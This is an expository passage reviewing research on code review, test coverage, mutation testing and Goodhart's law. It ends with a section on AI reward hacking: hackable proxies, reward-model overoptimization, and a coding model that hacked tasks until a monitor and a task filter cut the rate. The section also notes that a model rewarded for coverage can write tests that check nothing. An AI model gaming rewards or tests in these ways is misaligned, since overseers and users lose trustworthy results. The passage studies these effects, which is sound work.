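In the network for the two Qt releases, one review measure, the number of changes without discussion, remained directly linked to defects. Directories with no such changes had a 7% chance of a defect, and those with two or more had a 41% chance. But Krutauz and colleagues counted these changes, whereas McIntosh and colleagues in 2014 had used their share of all changes. The count partly measures how busy a directory is, because a directory needs a fair amount of activity to collect several undiscussed changes. A high share of undiscussed changes is still a reasonable reason to look closer at a directory in Qt, but there is no good evidence that it predicts defects elsewhere.

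### What reviewers miss

Studies of single reviews avoid some of these problems because they do not aggregate activity by directory. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) linked 28,127 reviews at Mozilla to the commits that followed. According to SZZ, 54% of the reviews had missed a bug. That figure is probably too high, because Mozilla's tracker also holds feature requests and the study had to count every entry as a bug. In more recent Firefox data, Mozilla's own records list about 26% of changes as the cause of a regression (a break in something that used to work).

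Kononenko and colleagues fitted regressions to see which reviews missed bugs. Their coefficients translate into rough differences in the chance of a miss, if the logarithms they used are natural ones:

| Comparison | Change in the chance of a missed bug |
|---|---|
| A change of 200 lines instead of 20 | +23 percentage points |
| Three developers commenting instead of one | −9 points |
| A reviewer with 1,000 past reviews instead of 100 | −3 points |
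| Nine reviews waiting in the reviewer's queue instead of one | +3 points |

Commit size predicts defects far better than any reviewer characteristic, though SZZ exaggerates the effect of size because it labels large commits as defect-introducing more often. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation.

Reviewers missed fewer bugs when more people joined the discussion, but in two of the four datasets they missed slightly more when they wrote more comments themselves. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who comments a lot may be worried about the patch. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation in *Does Order Matter?*, a study of 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects. They marked a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it contained a bug fix. For pull requests of equal size, files with a missed bug had 17% higher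 odds of having received a comment. The labels are crude, since they mark more than half of the files as having missed bugs, but reviewers do seem to comment more on risky code without catching everything in it.

Reviewers' attention is also limited. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 9%. They also describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence than the pull request data that the order of files affects what reviewers catch. The difference was small in the pull requests Rahman and colleagues studied, where 57% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 62% of those in thirtieth.

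Most of what reviewers find would never appear in a count of defects. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which 75% of the problems found in review made the code harder to change later, for example because it was hard to follow, but didn't affect what it did when it ran. A long discussion about names and structure may be worth having, but it won't necessarily reduce the number of bugs reported after release.

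### Who reviews, and how many

Reviewers' expertise has a better record as a predictor than the number of comments. Krutauz and colleagues cite experiments on formal inspections by Porter and colleagues, in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found and changes to the procedure made almost no difference. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) counted both reviewing and writing code as experience with a module. Modules were more likely to be defective if their reviewers lacked both kinds, according to the summary in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024). The Mozilla result for experienced reviewers is consistent with this, but in Chrome a measure of missing expertise was significant in only some releases. The direction of the effect is fairly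 consistent across studies, but the effect is modest and depends on how expertise is measured.

How a reviewer is chosen may also matter. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,318 Firefox changes. The odds of a regression were 30% lower when the author of a change sent the review request to a group, so that any member could take it, than when they asked a particular person. Neither the number of reviewers nor the author's experience explained the difference. Kucera and colleagues' best guess is that people who volunteer for a review know the code better than those the author picks, but they did not test this directly. Authors may also send different kinds of changes to groups.

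The number of reviewers made no significant difference to regressions in the same data (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no effect). But the average Firefox change had only 1.16 completed reviews, so there was too little variation to conclude that a second reviewer is useless. Combined with the Chrome and Qt network, the result suggests that reviewer count alone is a poor predictor of defects.

### Why the number of review cycles has no fixed sign

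*Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) treats the numbers of review rounds, reviewers and comments as signs of a thorough review, which should reduce bugs. Yet in the Firefox data, changes that went through more versions were more likely to cause a regression, with an odds ratio of 1.20. Both can be right, because many cycles may mean that a careful reviewer kept asking for improvements, or that the change was difficult and the author kept getting it wrong. Similarly, a single cycle may mean that the work was clean, or that the reviewer approved it without reading it.

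A made-up project with 1,000 pull requests shows how these can combine. Half of the changes are easy and half are hard, and reviewers usually send the hard ones back more than once.

| | One cycle | Several cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Easy changes | 40 of 400 defective (10%) | 5 of 100 defective (5%) |
| Hard changes | 40 of 100 defective (40%) | 120 of 400 defective (30%) |
| All changes | 80 of 500 defective (16%) | 125 of 500 defective (25%) |

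Across all changes, having several review cycles is correlated with more defects (+0.11), but the correlation is −0.07 among easy changes and −0.09 among hard ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 80% of the changes with several cycles are hard, compared with 20% of those with one. If half the changes in each group were hard, 25% of the one-cycle changes would be defective, compared with 17.5% of those with several cycles. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that long reviews are bad for quality in this project.

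The correlation between review cycles and defects in a real project depends on what varies most. It should be negative if everyone does similar work but some reviewers are careless, and positive if reviewers are equally careful but the tasks differ. Reviewers also adjust their effort to the risk they see. Mozilla developers told Kucera and colleagues that they check patches from outside contributors more rigorously than those from staff, partly because an outsider may not be around to fix a regression.

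Controlling for difficulty would solve the problem, but repositories don't record it. Kucera and colleagues controlled for the lines added and removed, the number of files, the type of task, the team and the author's experience, but a two-line change to code that coordinates several processors can be harder than renaming a function in 50 files. The odds ratio of 1.20 could therefore reflect difficulty that these variables miss. The same table gives an odds ratio of 1.06 for time to acceptance, which was measured in seconds. The odds can't rise by 6% every second, so the variables must have been rescaled, probably to standard deviations, and 1.20 isn't the effect of one more cycle. Authors can also upload a new version without being asked, so the number of versions only approximates the number of cycles.

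Krutauz and colleagues also counted versions by directory and found no direct connection with defects. Directories with more versions tended to have more minor authors, probably because people who rarely work on a module submit code that needs more correction. On this evidence, an unusually high number of cycles is a reason to look at a change again, but it doesn't measure how well the reviewer did.

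Time to approval is ambiguous in the same way, and it also includes time spent waiting. A change may sit for a week because it is controversial or because the reviewer is on holiday. In the Firefox data, the number of versions and comments accounted for 79% of what the model could explain about time to acceptance, so much of the predictable part of a delay reflects discussion and rework. Very fast approval can instead indicate a hasty review. The Qt measure of haste compared the time taken with the number of lines to read, which at least identifies reviews that nobody could have done properly, but it predicted defects in only one of the three releases.

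## Does test coverage predict defects?

Test coverage measures how much of the code a test suite runs. People often confuse two questions about it. The first is whether a test suite with higher coverage is better at finding faults, and the second is whether code with higher coverage has fewer defects after release. The answers can differ. For example, if a team tests its riskiest code most thoroughly, the files with the best tests may also have the most defects.

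### What coverage and mutation score measure

Suppose a shop ships orders of 50 or more for free and charges 5 for the rest. A developer writes this function:

```
def shipping(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The bug is in the third line, which should have `>=` instead of `>`. A customer who spends exactly 50 has to pay for shipping.

A test that calls `shipping(80)` runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each decision, is only 50% because the condition was never false. Adding the call `shipping(20)` raises branch coverage to 100%. But if the test makes these calls without checking the results, it will pass whatever fee the function returns, unless the function crashes.

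Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect changes to the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, with one small alteration in each, and runs the tests on all of them. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For example, a tool could make four mutants of the shipping function. The first sets the normal fee to 6, the second sets the free fee to 1, the third reverses the condition to `total <= 50`, and the fourth changes it to `total >= 50`.

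| Test | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutants killed | Finds the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with 80, checks nothing | 100% | 50% | 0 of 4 | No |
| Calls with 80 and 20, checks nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 of 4 | No |
| Same calls, checks that 80 gives 0 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 4 | No |
| Same calls, also checks that 20 gives 5 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 4 | No |

Adding a single assertion, a check that a result has a certain value, raises the mutation score from 0 to 50% without changing the coverage. The `>=` mutant survives all four tests. It differs from the original only when the total is exactly 50, so it shows the developer which test is missing. A developer who knows the shop's rule will assert that 50 gives 0, and the test will fail and expose the bug. If the developer instead copies the expected value from the program's output, the test will assert that 50 gives 5. This kills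 the last mutant and brings the mutation score to 100%, but the test now passes only if the bug remains.

Tools compute both scores from the code, so neither can show whether the code does what its users need. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted list without altering the original. A test can run every line and confirm that the returned list is sorted without checking that the original is unchanged.

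Mutation scores have a technical problem too, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a loop counts up from 0 and stops when the counter equals 10, changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference. No program can identify all of these equivalent mutants, so researchers often assume that any mutant a project's full test suite misses is equivalent.

### Do suites with higher coverage find more faults?

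In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random subsets of the tests that came with five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 1,000 subsets of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, and measured each subset's coverage and the number of mutants it killed.

The table gives their results for statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage. The figures are Kendall's τ, which compares the subsets in pairs. A τ of 0.94 means that the subset with higher coverage also killed more mutants in 97% of pairs, while a τ of 0 means that it did so in only half.

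| Program | τ with share of all mutants killed | τ with share killed in the code the subset ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When all mutants are counted, coverage correlates with the number killed partly because no test can kill a mutant in code it never runs. Counting only the mutants in code that the subset of tests ran removes this effect. In the database HSQLDB, the correlation then becomes negative, because some tests run a lot of code but check little of it.

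The other problem is size, because a subset of 1,000 tests will nearly always have more coverage than a subset of 10 and also kill more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of equal size, the correlations always fell. For Joda Time, a date library, they dropped to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, the correlation with all mutants remained between 0.46 and 0.85. In general, coverage was moderately correlated with the share of all mutants killed and only weakly with the share of mutants killed in the code that the tests ran. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps identify under-tested code but should not be a quality target.

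They also treated every mutant that the full suite missed as equivalent to the original code, up to 35% of the mutants in one program. They therefore compared the subsets only on faults that the full suite could find.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that holding the number of tests constant is the wrong comparison. Developers who are not aiming for a set number of tests may notice an untested branch and write a test for it, which raises the coverage, the number of tests and the chance of catching a fault. Comparing only suites of equal size then removes part of the benefit of aiming for coverage. The correlation between coverage and fault detection would also fall if size were a true confounder, so the fall alone cannot show which explanation is right. The number of tests is also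 a poor measure of effort, because a developer can put ten checks into one test or spread them over ten.

Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs from Java projects. For each fault, they went through the project's tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran code that the earlier ones had not. They repeated this 100 times and compared the results with random selections of the same size. The tests chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault, so coverage helps to choose tests even when the number of tests is fixed. These tests also did at least as well as tests chosen to kill mutants, until there was no new code left to cover.

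But developers had already written the tests in this experiment for their own reasons, presumably with assertions in most cases, so the result doesn't carry over to tests written only to raise coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, a 2020 paper that reviews this literature, cites work by Zhang and Mesbah in which the number of assertions was strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness.

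Coverage looks more useful when researchers compare different projects. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Gopinath and colleagues of 250 Java projects, in which statement coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants killed. Adding test suite size did not improve the prediction. The correlation may arise because developers who take testing seriously tend to both cover more code and write better assertions. Coverage would then partly measure how careful the developers are, and forcing a careless team to reach the same coverage would not give it equally good tests.

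### Do mutation scores track real faults?

A mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, using 357 real faults in five Java programs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the correlation between killing mutants and detecting the fault was moderate to strong, exceeded the correlation for coverage, and remained significant after controlling for coverage.

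Papadakis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 with 231 faults from the same collection. They drew thousands of random test sets for each fault. Among sets of equal size, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was weak or negligible.

Chen and colleagues show that much of this weakness comes from the arithmetic. Each test set either detects the fault or does not, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome has a ceiling. If the mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the ceiling is

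r = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of test sets that detect the fault, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The ceiling is 0.8 when half of the sets detect the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

In the Closure compiler, for example, one fault is detected by 23 of the 6,068 available tests. A random selection of 10% of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, so the correlation can be at most 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.31 looks weak on the usual scale but is more than half of that maximum. Another fault is detected by 42% of the tests, so practically every selection detects it, and the correlation at each fixed size was zero.

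If size were the hidden cause, holding it constant should weaken the correlation for every fault. But for a fault that only one test detects, the correlation was higher at fixed sizes (0.57 to 0.70) than when size varied (0.39). This is a strong objection to the 2018 result but a weaker one to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each subset on thousands of mutants rather than on one fault, so the ceiling does not apply to them.

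Chen and colleagues also found that mutants remain useful after more tests stop increasing coverage. Choosing tests first for coverage and then for killing mutants gave the highest chance of detecting the fault at every stage. Suites reduced to the tests needed to kill the same mutants usually still detected the fault, while suites reduced to the tests needed for the same coverage lost much of their ability to detect it.

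### Tests written by language models

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated these analyses with 101,123 tests that eleven language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had a correct version and a version with a real bug. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the correct version and failed on the buggy one.

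When the models wrote tests from the correct version, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs (r = 0.86), as did those with higher mutation scores (also 0.86). When Zhao and colleagues kept ten tests from each suite, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.83. Each correlation is based on only 13 points, with two of the models counted twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. Among suites by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2. As with the 250 projects, coverage seems to distinguish between authors better than between suites by the same author. A more capable model probably covers more branches and also writes better assertions.

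The correlation with coverage was weak throughout when the models wrote tests from the buggy version of the code. One buggy text comparison function treated identical text as different if Java stored it in two different types of object. A model given this code wrote a test asserting that the two were different. This is the same mistake as asserting that an order of 50 costs 5 to ship, and covering more of the code does not prevent it. Mutation scores can't help either, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and current models may be better at working out what faulty code was supposed to do.

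### Does well-covered code have fewer defects after release?

In *Code coverage and postrelease defects* (2017), Kochhar, Lo and colleagues ran the tests of 100 open-source Java projects and collected the bugs reported in the same releases. Average coverage was 38%. The rank correlation between a project's coverage and its number of bugs was −0.06, and between coverage and bugs per line of code it was +0.16. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

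They did find a significant correlation of −0.36 between coverage and the number of bugs after dividing coverage by the project's total complexity. Project size probably explains this, since large projects have more complexity and more bugs. The correlation disappeared when they also divided the number of bugs by lines of code.

For single files, the correlation between line coverage and bugs was −0.02, which Kochhar and colleagues read as no correlation. Their totals for 33,798 files look rather different. The last column is calculated from their counts of bugs and lines.

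| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs | Bugs per 1,000 files | Bugs per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20,212 | 588 | 29 | 27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 84 | 31 | 22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 78 | 21 | 16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 91 | 13 | 14 |

Files with at least 80% coverage had about half as many bugs per line as files with less than 30%. This is compatible with a tiny correlation because bugs were rare. There were 841 in all, so at least 97% of the files had none. Even if every bug was in a different file, comparing only the top and bottom groups would give a correlation of −0.05.

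Part of the difference may come from other properties of the files. In a regression that adjusted for complexity, recent changes and the number of other classes each file used, Kochhar and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of branch coverage was associated with 0.3% fewer bugs. They call this effect very small. At that rate, a file with 80% coverage would have about 16% fewer bugs than a similar file with 20%, which is a modest difference. The data cannot show that the tests caused it.

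Earlier evidence from industry was also mixed. In 2009, Mockus and colleagues studied Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. Kochhar and colleagues recount that higher coverage correlated weakly with fewer defects at Avaya, but with more defects at Microsoft. The Microsoft result could mean that teams tested the code they were most worried about. After adjusting for other factors, Mockus and colleagues found slightly fewer defects where coverage was higher, though reaching that coverage took more testing effort. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.17 between statement coverage and defects across 680 data points, so coverage accounted for about 3% of the variation in defects.

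The results are clearer when researchers compare tested code with untested code. Ahmed and colleagues, cited by Kochhar and colleagues, found half as many bug fixes in parts of programs run by at least one test as in parts run by none. The percentage of statements covered correlated only weakly with bug fixes. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) made a similar comparison in SAP HANA, a large commercial database. In 70 of 72 periods, the covered code had fewer bugs than it would have if bugs were spread evenly.

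The SAP paper's comparison doesn't establish its conclusion that enforcing high coverage goals can reduce defects. Covered and uncovered code may differ in age, purpose or ownership. Developers may also leave code untested because it is hard to test, and such code may also be hard to write correctly. The first test for a piece of code may well prevent more defects than the tenth because it catches the most obvious failures, but these studies cannot separate that effect from the other differences.

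### How Google uses coverage and mutants

Google shows developers coverage and surviving mutants while they work on changes. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises Ivankovic and colleagues' study of the company's coverage system, which runs continuously and displays results in the tools developers already use. Developers were strongly positive about the system, mainly if it was easy to use and did not slow them down. The study also reported measurable improvements in test quality and code review efficiency, but neither is a count of the defects that reached users.

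Google's mutation testing resembles the best strategy in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which uses coverage first and then mutants. Google chose its approach because it was practical and efficient, and the experiment later gave independent evidence that it works. During review, developers see mutants that the tests failed to kill. If the `>=` mutant survives in the shipping function, the author and the reviewer can discuss what should happen at exactly 50. They can also ignore a mutant that doesn't matter, which would be harder if they had to reach a fixed score.

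### What a coverage figure can show

Low coverage is reliable evidence of a gap in testing, because no test can catch a fault in a line it never runs. In the checkout file from the first section, 51 of the 204 lines did not run during the tests. A reviewer can read those lines and decide whether they matter, since they may be a harmless error message or the code that charges the customer's card.

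High coverage is weak evidence of good testing, because a team with a coverage quota, or a model rewarded for coverage, can reach 100% by running every line without checking any results. A high mutation score rules out tests that check nothing, but the tests' expected values may still be wrong.

Researchers still disagree about whether higher coverage improves fault detection when the number of tests is held constant, and about how well mutation scores predict fault detection within one project. They also don't know how much of the lower defect rate in covered code is due to the tests. Finding out would require an experiment in which developers add tests to randomly chosen modules.

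## Why can a good predictor fail once it becomes a target?

The studies described so far mostly observed developers who had no reported incentive to reach a particular churn or coverage figure. A target gives developers a reason to change the figure, and how they change it may alter its relationship with defects.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend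 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls that he meant this as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The popular wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar point, probably earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils'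 test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking the goal once it becomes a target. Campbell's law also predicts that the work itself gets worse. For example, a test coverage quota could lead developers to write tests that check nothing. Managers would then learn less from the coverage figure, and developers would have to maintain the useless tests.

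### Four ways the relationship can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric can fail as a target, which often occur together. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the metric be imperfect. If the metric equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. Suppose a module's coverage depends on how thorough its tests are and on how much trivial code it contains, which almost any test will run. If these two factors are independent, normally distributed and contribute equally to the variation in coverage, then when a module scores 20 points above average, thorough testing accounts for only about 10 of those points. In general, the goal's share of the difference is Var(goal) ÷ (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

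A higher score still means better tests on average in this case, but that depends on extreme errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Churn could behave this way, because a tool that reformats a whole project may change 100,000 lines without affecting what the program does. The highest churn figures may therefore belong to some of the safest commits.

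Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a metric beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the outcome. Suppose most changes in a project go through one to four review cycles, and among equally difficult changes, those with more cycles have fewer defects. A manager cannot tell from these records what would happen if ten cycles were required. Reviewers might run out of real problems after the fourth cycle and start requesting cosmetic edits, each of which could introduce a bug. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than noise. A manager can allow for noise by discounting high scores, but data from the usual range give little warning of a sharp change outside it.

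Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric without changing whatever connected it to the goal. Capping edits to the tax module in the first section would do this, because the confusing rules would remain. Causal Goodhart doesn't require extreme values or bad intentions. Suppose a developer rewrites the same ten lines in five commits. Each commit adds ten lines and deletes ten, so the churn is 100. If the team starts combining such commits before merging them, the churn falls to 20, but the merged code is identical.

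In adversarial Goodhart, the metric fails because other people have goals of their own. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, people change something that affects the metric but had previously stayed constant or gone unnoticed. For test coverage, this could be the share of tests that contain assertions. Developers who write tests for their own reasons usually check the results, so a study can ignore that share without much harm. If a bonus depends on coverage, the share may fall, and the old correlation will no longer hold.

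### Why effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output, because most jobs combine several tasks and a reward for one draws effort away from others that the employer can't measure.

Suppose a developer needs ten more tests to reach a coverage target and has ten hours. A test with assertions takes an hour and one without takes 15 minutes. The developer can spend any time left over on support tickets, which take 2.5 hours each.

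| | Tests with assertions | Tests without assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write ten tests | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Reported coverage | On target | On target |
| Time left | None | 7.5 hours |
| Tickets closed | 0 | 3 |
| Tests that check a result | 10 | 0 |

A manager who sees only coverage and closed tickets will prefer the developer who left out the assertions. That developer isn't necessarily dishonest, since anyone short of time is likely to cut work that nobody measures. A larger bonus for coverage would not help, because both developers would receive it.

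The model also gives the best size for the bonus. If we ignore the fact that employees dislike uncertain pay, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is

B₁ − sB₂,

where B₁ is the value of that unit to the employer, B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour spent raising coverage is worth 40 and an hour spent checking results is worth 60. If each extra hour on coverage displaces half an hour of checking, the best reward is 40 − 30 = 10 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the result is −20, and a fixed salary is better than any bonus. Taking employees' dislike of risk into account reduces the best bonus further. The argument assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If nobody would write assertions unless paid to, a coverage bonus would have none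 to displace.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

AI researchers call a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly a proxy. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible for a higher proxy score to come with a worse result. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

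J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total reward a policy earns.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses a cleaning robot to show how a proxy can favor the worse result. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy gives one point for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 points and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 point and is worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, this proxy would be unhackable, because cleaning more rooms would always be worth more. Line coverage has the same weakness because it counts all lines equally. Testing ten lines that write log messages raises it more than testing five lines that charge a customer's card.

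Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and those that give every policy the same score.

The argument is simplest when the agent can choose at random between whole policies. Suppose one policy is best on both coverage and quality, and another is worst on both. A third policy gets 60% of the way from worst to best on coverage, but only 40% of the way on quality. An agent that tosses a coin between the best and worst policies gets 50% of the way on both. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy raises coverage but lowers quality, so coverage is hackable. There is no such pair only if every policy is equally far along both scales, in which case the two rankings are the same. If the agent has a limited list of policies, as the robot does,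 there are always useful unhackable proxies that do not exactly match the true ranking.

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), cites Skalse and colleagues' work to support its view that reward hacking is inevitable when a model keeps optimising an imperfect objective. The theorem proves only that a policy with a higher score and a worse result exists, not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also covers harmless cases. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit to a robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change, which a robot is unlikely to discover how to do while learning to wash dishes.

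*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to the situation in software teams. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than the base policy. For example, when cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and journeys took longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of epidemic control and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human preferences.

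They also proved that an agent can reliably improve on the base policy if its reward includes a large enough penalty for departing from the base policy's behaviour. The penalty can be smaller when the original correlation is stronger. By analogy, a modest coverage target may be safe while developers still write tests much as they did before. But coverage and defects correlate only weakly within projects, which would leave little room to raise the target safely.

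### How much optimisation a proxy can stand

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true result changes as a model optimises a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" model's judgements instead. They trained smaller proxy models on these judgements, optimised a language model against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

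They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured how far the behaviour had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

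The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises from 0 to 0.75 at d = 1 and peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and returns to 0 at d = 4. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would not notice the decline.

Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because under regressional Goodhart alone the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, though more slowly. Either large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, or another of the four mechanisms contributed. Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the peak gold score.

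These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm.

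They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the peak gold score closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although log M fitted nearly as well. A 500-fold increase in M over that range raises √log M by only about 40%. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges, and they selected among ready-made answers instead of retraining the language model.

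A coverage percentage comes from a fixed formula, so more data cannot make it a better proxy. People have to change what it measures or add other checks. The Qwen Team similarly argues that developers must keep improving the rewards for coding models as the models become more capable.

### Directing attention or rewarding people

A metric can direct attention without rewarding anyone. Suppose a team leader lists the files with the lowest coverage every Monday and asks a colleague to spend two hours reading the worst of them. The developers who wrote those files gain nothing from higher coverage, so they have little reason to change how they test, and the relationship between coverage and defects can persist. Because the metric is noisy, the colleague will sometimes read a harmless file, which wastes a little time. If the leader pays a bonus for coverage instead, developers have a reason to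 raise it in the easiest way, and all four mechanisms can operate.

Attention can still create incentives, so this protection may not last. Developers may split large commits to stay off the list if they dislike the extra scrutiny or suspect that the figures will end up in their appraisals. But a weaker correlation doesn't prove gaming, because the extra reading may have prevented defects in the listed files, leaving them with no more defects than other files.

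### When targets raise quality

People can ignore a metric that only directs their attention. Google's bug predictions, which carried no reward, produced no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. A target can lead people to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, and even a test without assertions will catch a crash. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) warns against naive targets but also credits the wider use of metrics and targets with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education.

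A metric can also stop predicting defects because everyone meets the target. If review is compulsory and every change is reviewed, the share of changes reviewed is the same everywhere, so it can't help predict which code will have defects. The reviews may still reduce the number of defects.

A target is more likely to help if its metric has a causal link to quality. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so grades students on how many they ask. The students would probably ask more questions without learning more. Churn and review cycles have the same problem, since a team can change either number without improving the code. Coverage has a more direct link to quality, because running a line for the first time can expose a fault in it.

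Checking the work with information that the target does not reward also helps. For coverage, this could be a mutation score, a reviewer's reading of the tests, or the defects that users report later. The Qwen Team found that a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor of the model's behaviour cut the share of tasks its coding model solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

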